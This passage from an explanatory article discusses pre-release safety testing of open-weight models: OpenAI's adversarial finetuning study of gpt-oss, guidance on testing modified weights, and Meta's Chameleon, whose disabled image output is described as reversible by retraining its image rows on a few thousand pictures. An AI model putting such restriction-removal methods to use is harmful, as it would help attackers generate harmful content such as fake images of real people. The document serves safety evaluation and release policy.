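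On most of the biology tests, the finetuned gpt-oss scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High". In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The cybersecurity training achieved little, and none of the models completed an attack in simulated computer networks without hints. OpenAI concluded that the release added only a small risk, and these findings contributed to its decision to publish.

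Wallace and colleagues point out that they did not finetune the other open models as they did gpt-oss, so their comparison underestimates what an attacker could get from those models. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which is the safer error for a developer deciding on a release. The study may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself, since an attacker might find better data or build better tools around it.

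In general guidance from November 2026, Tse and colleagues describe testing under adversarial finetuning as a necessary step before an open release. They also list other changes to test, such as editing or merging weights and compressing the model, and advise developers to test again when they change the form of the release. The guidance is for models close to the best available. They consider simpler checks sufficient for models well below that level, which would include Chameleon as an image generator.

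Meta could have found the weakness in Chameleon's restriction with a simple check: retraining the image rows of its release candidate on a few thousand pictures, then testing the result for harmful images. It could also have tested the intact weights, which it had, for a good estimate of what outsiders might recover. Meta mentioned neither test in its announcement. OpenAI's study covered only biology and cybersecurity, so it is not a model for the image tests. Meta would have to compare a restored Chameleon with other open generators, finetuned with similar effort, on harms such as fake images of real people.

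Such tests would also show when disabling an output makes sense. Tse and colleagues recommend a full open release only if the risk stays acceptable for modified versions as well as for the original. If a restored Chameleon had met this standard, Meta could have released the model with image output enabled and spared researchers from having to restore it. If the restored model had been too dangerous, disabling the output would not have been enough, because removing the restriction took so little effort.

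Between these two outcomes, a disabled output can help only if most of the expected harm would come from people who would use a working feature but would not look for a modified download, or if the developer needs a few weeks to prepare a specific defence. For longer delays, Tse and colleagues suggest withholding the weights at first. They cite the release of GLM-5.3, in which vetted security partners tested the model before wider access began, and the full weights were released only after the safety evaluations.
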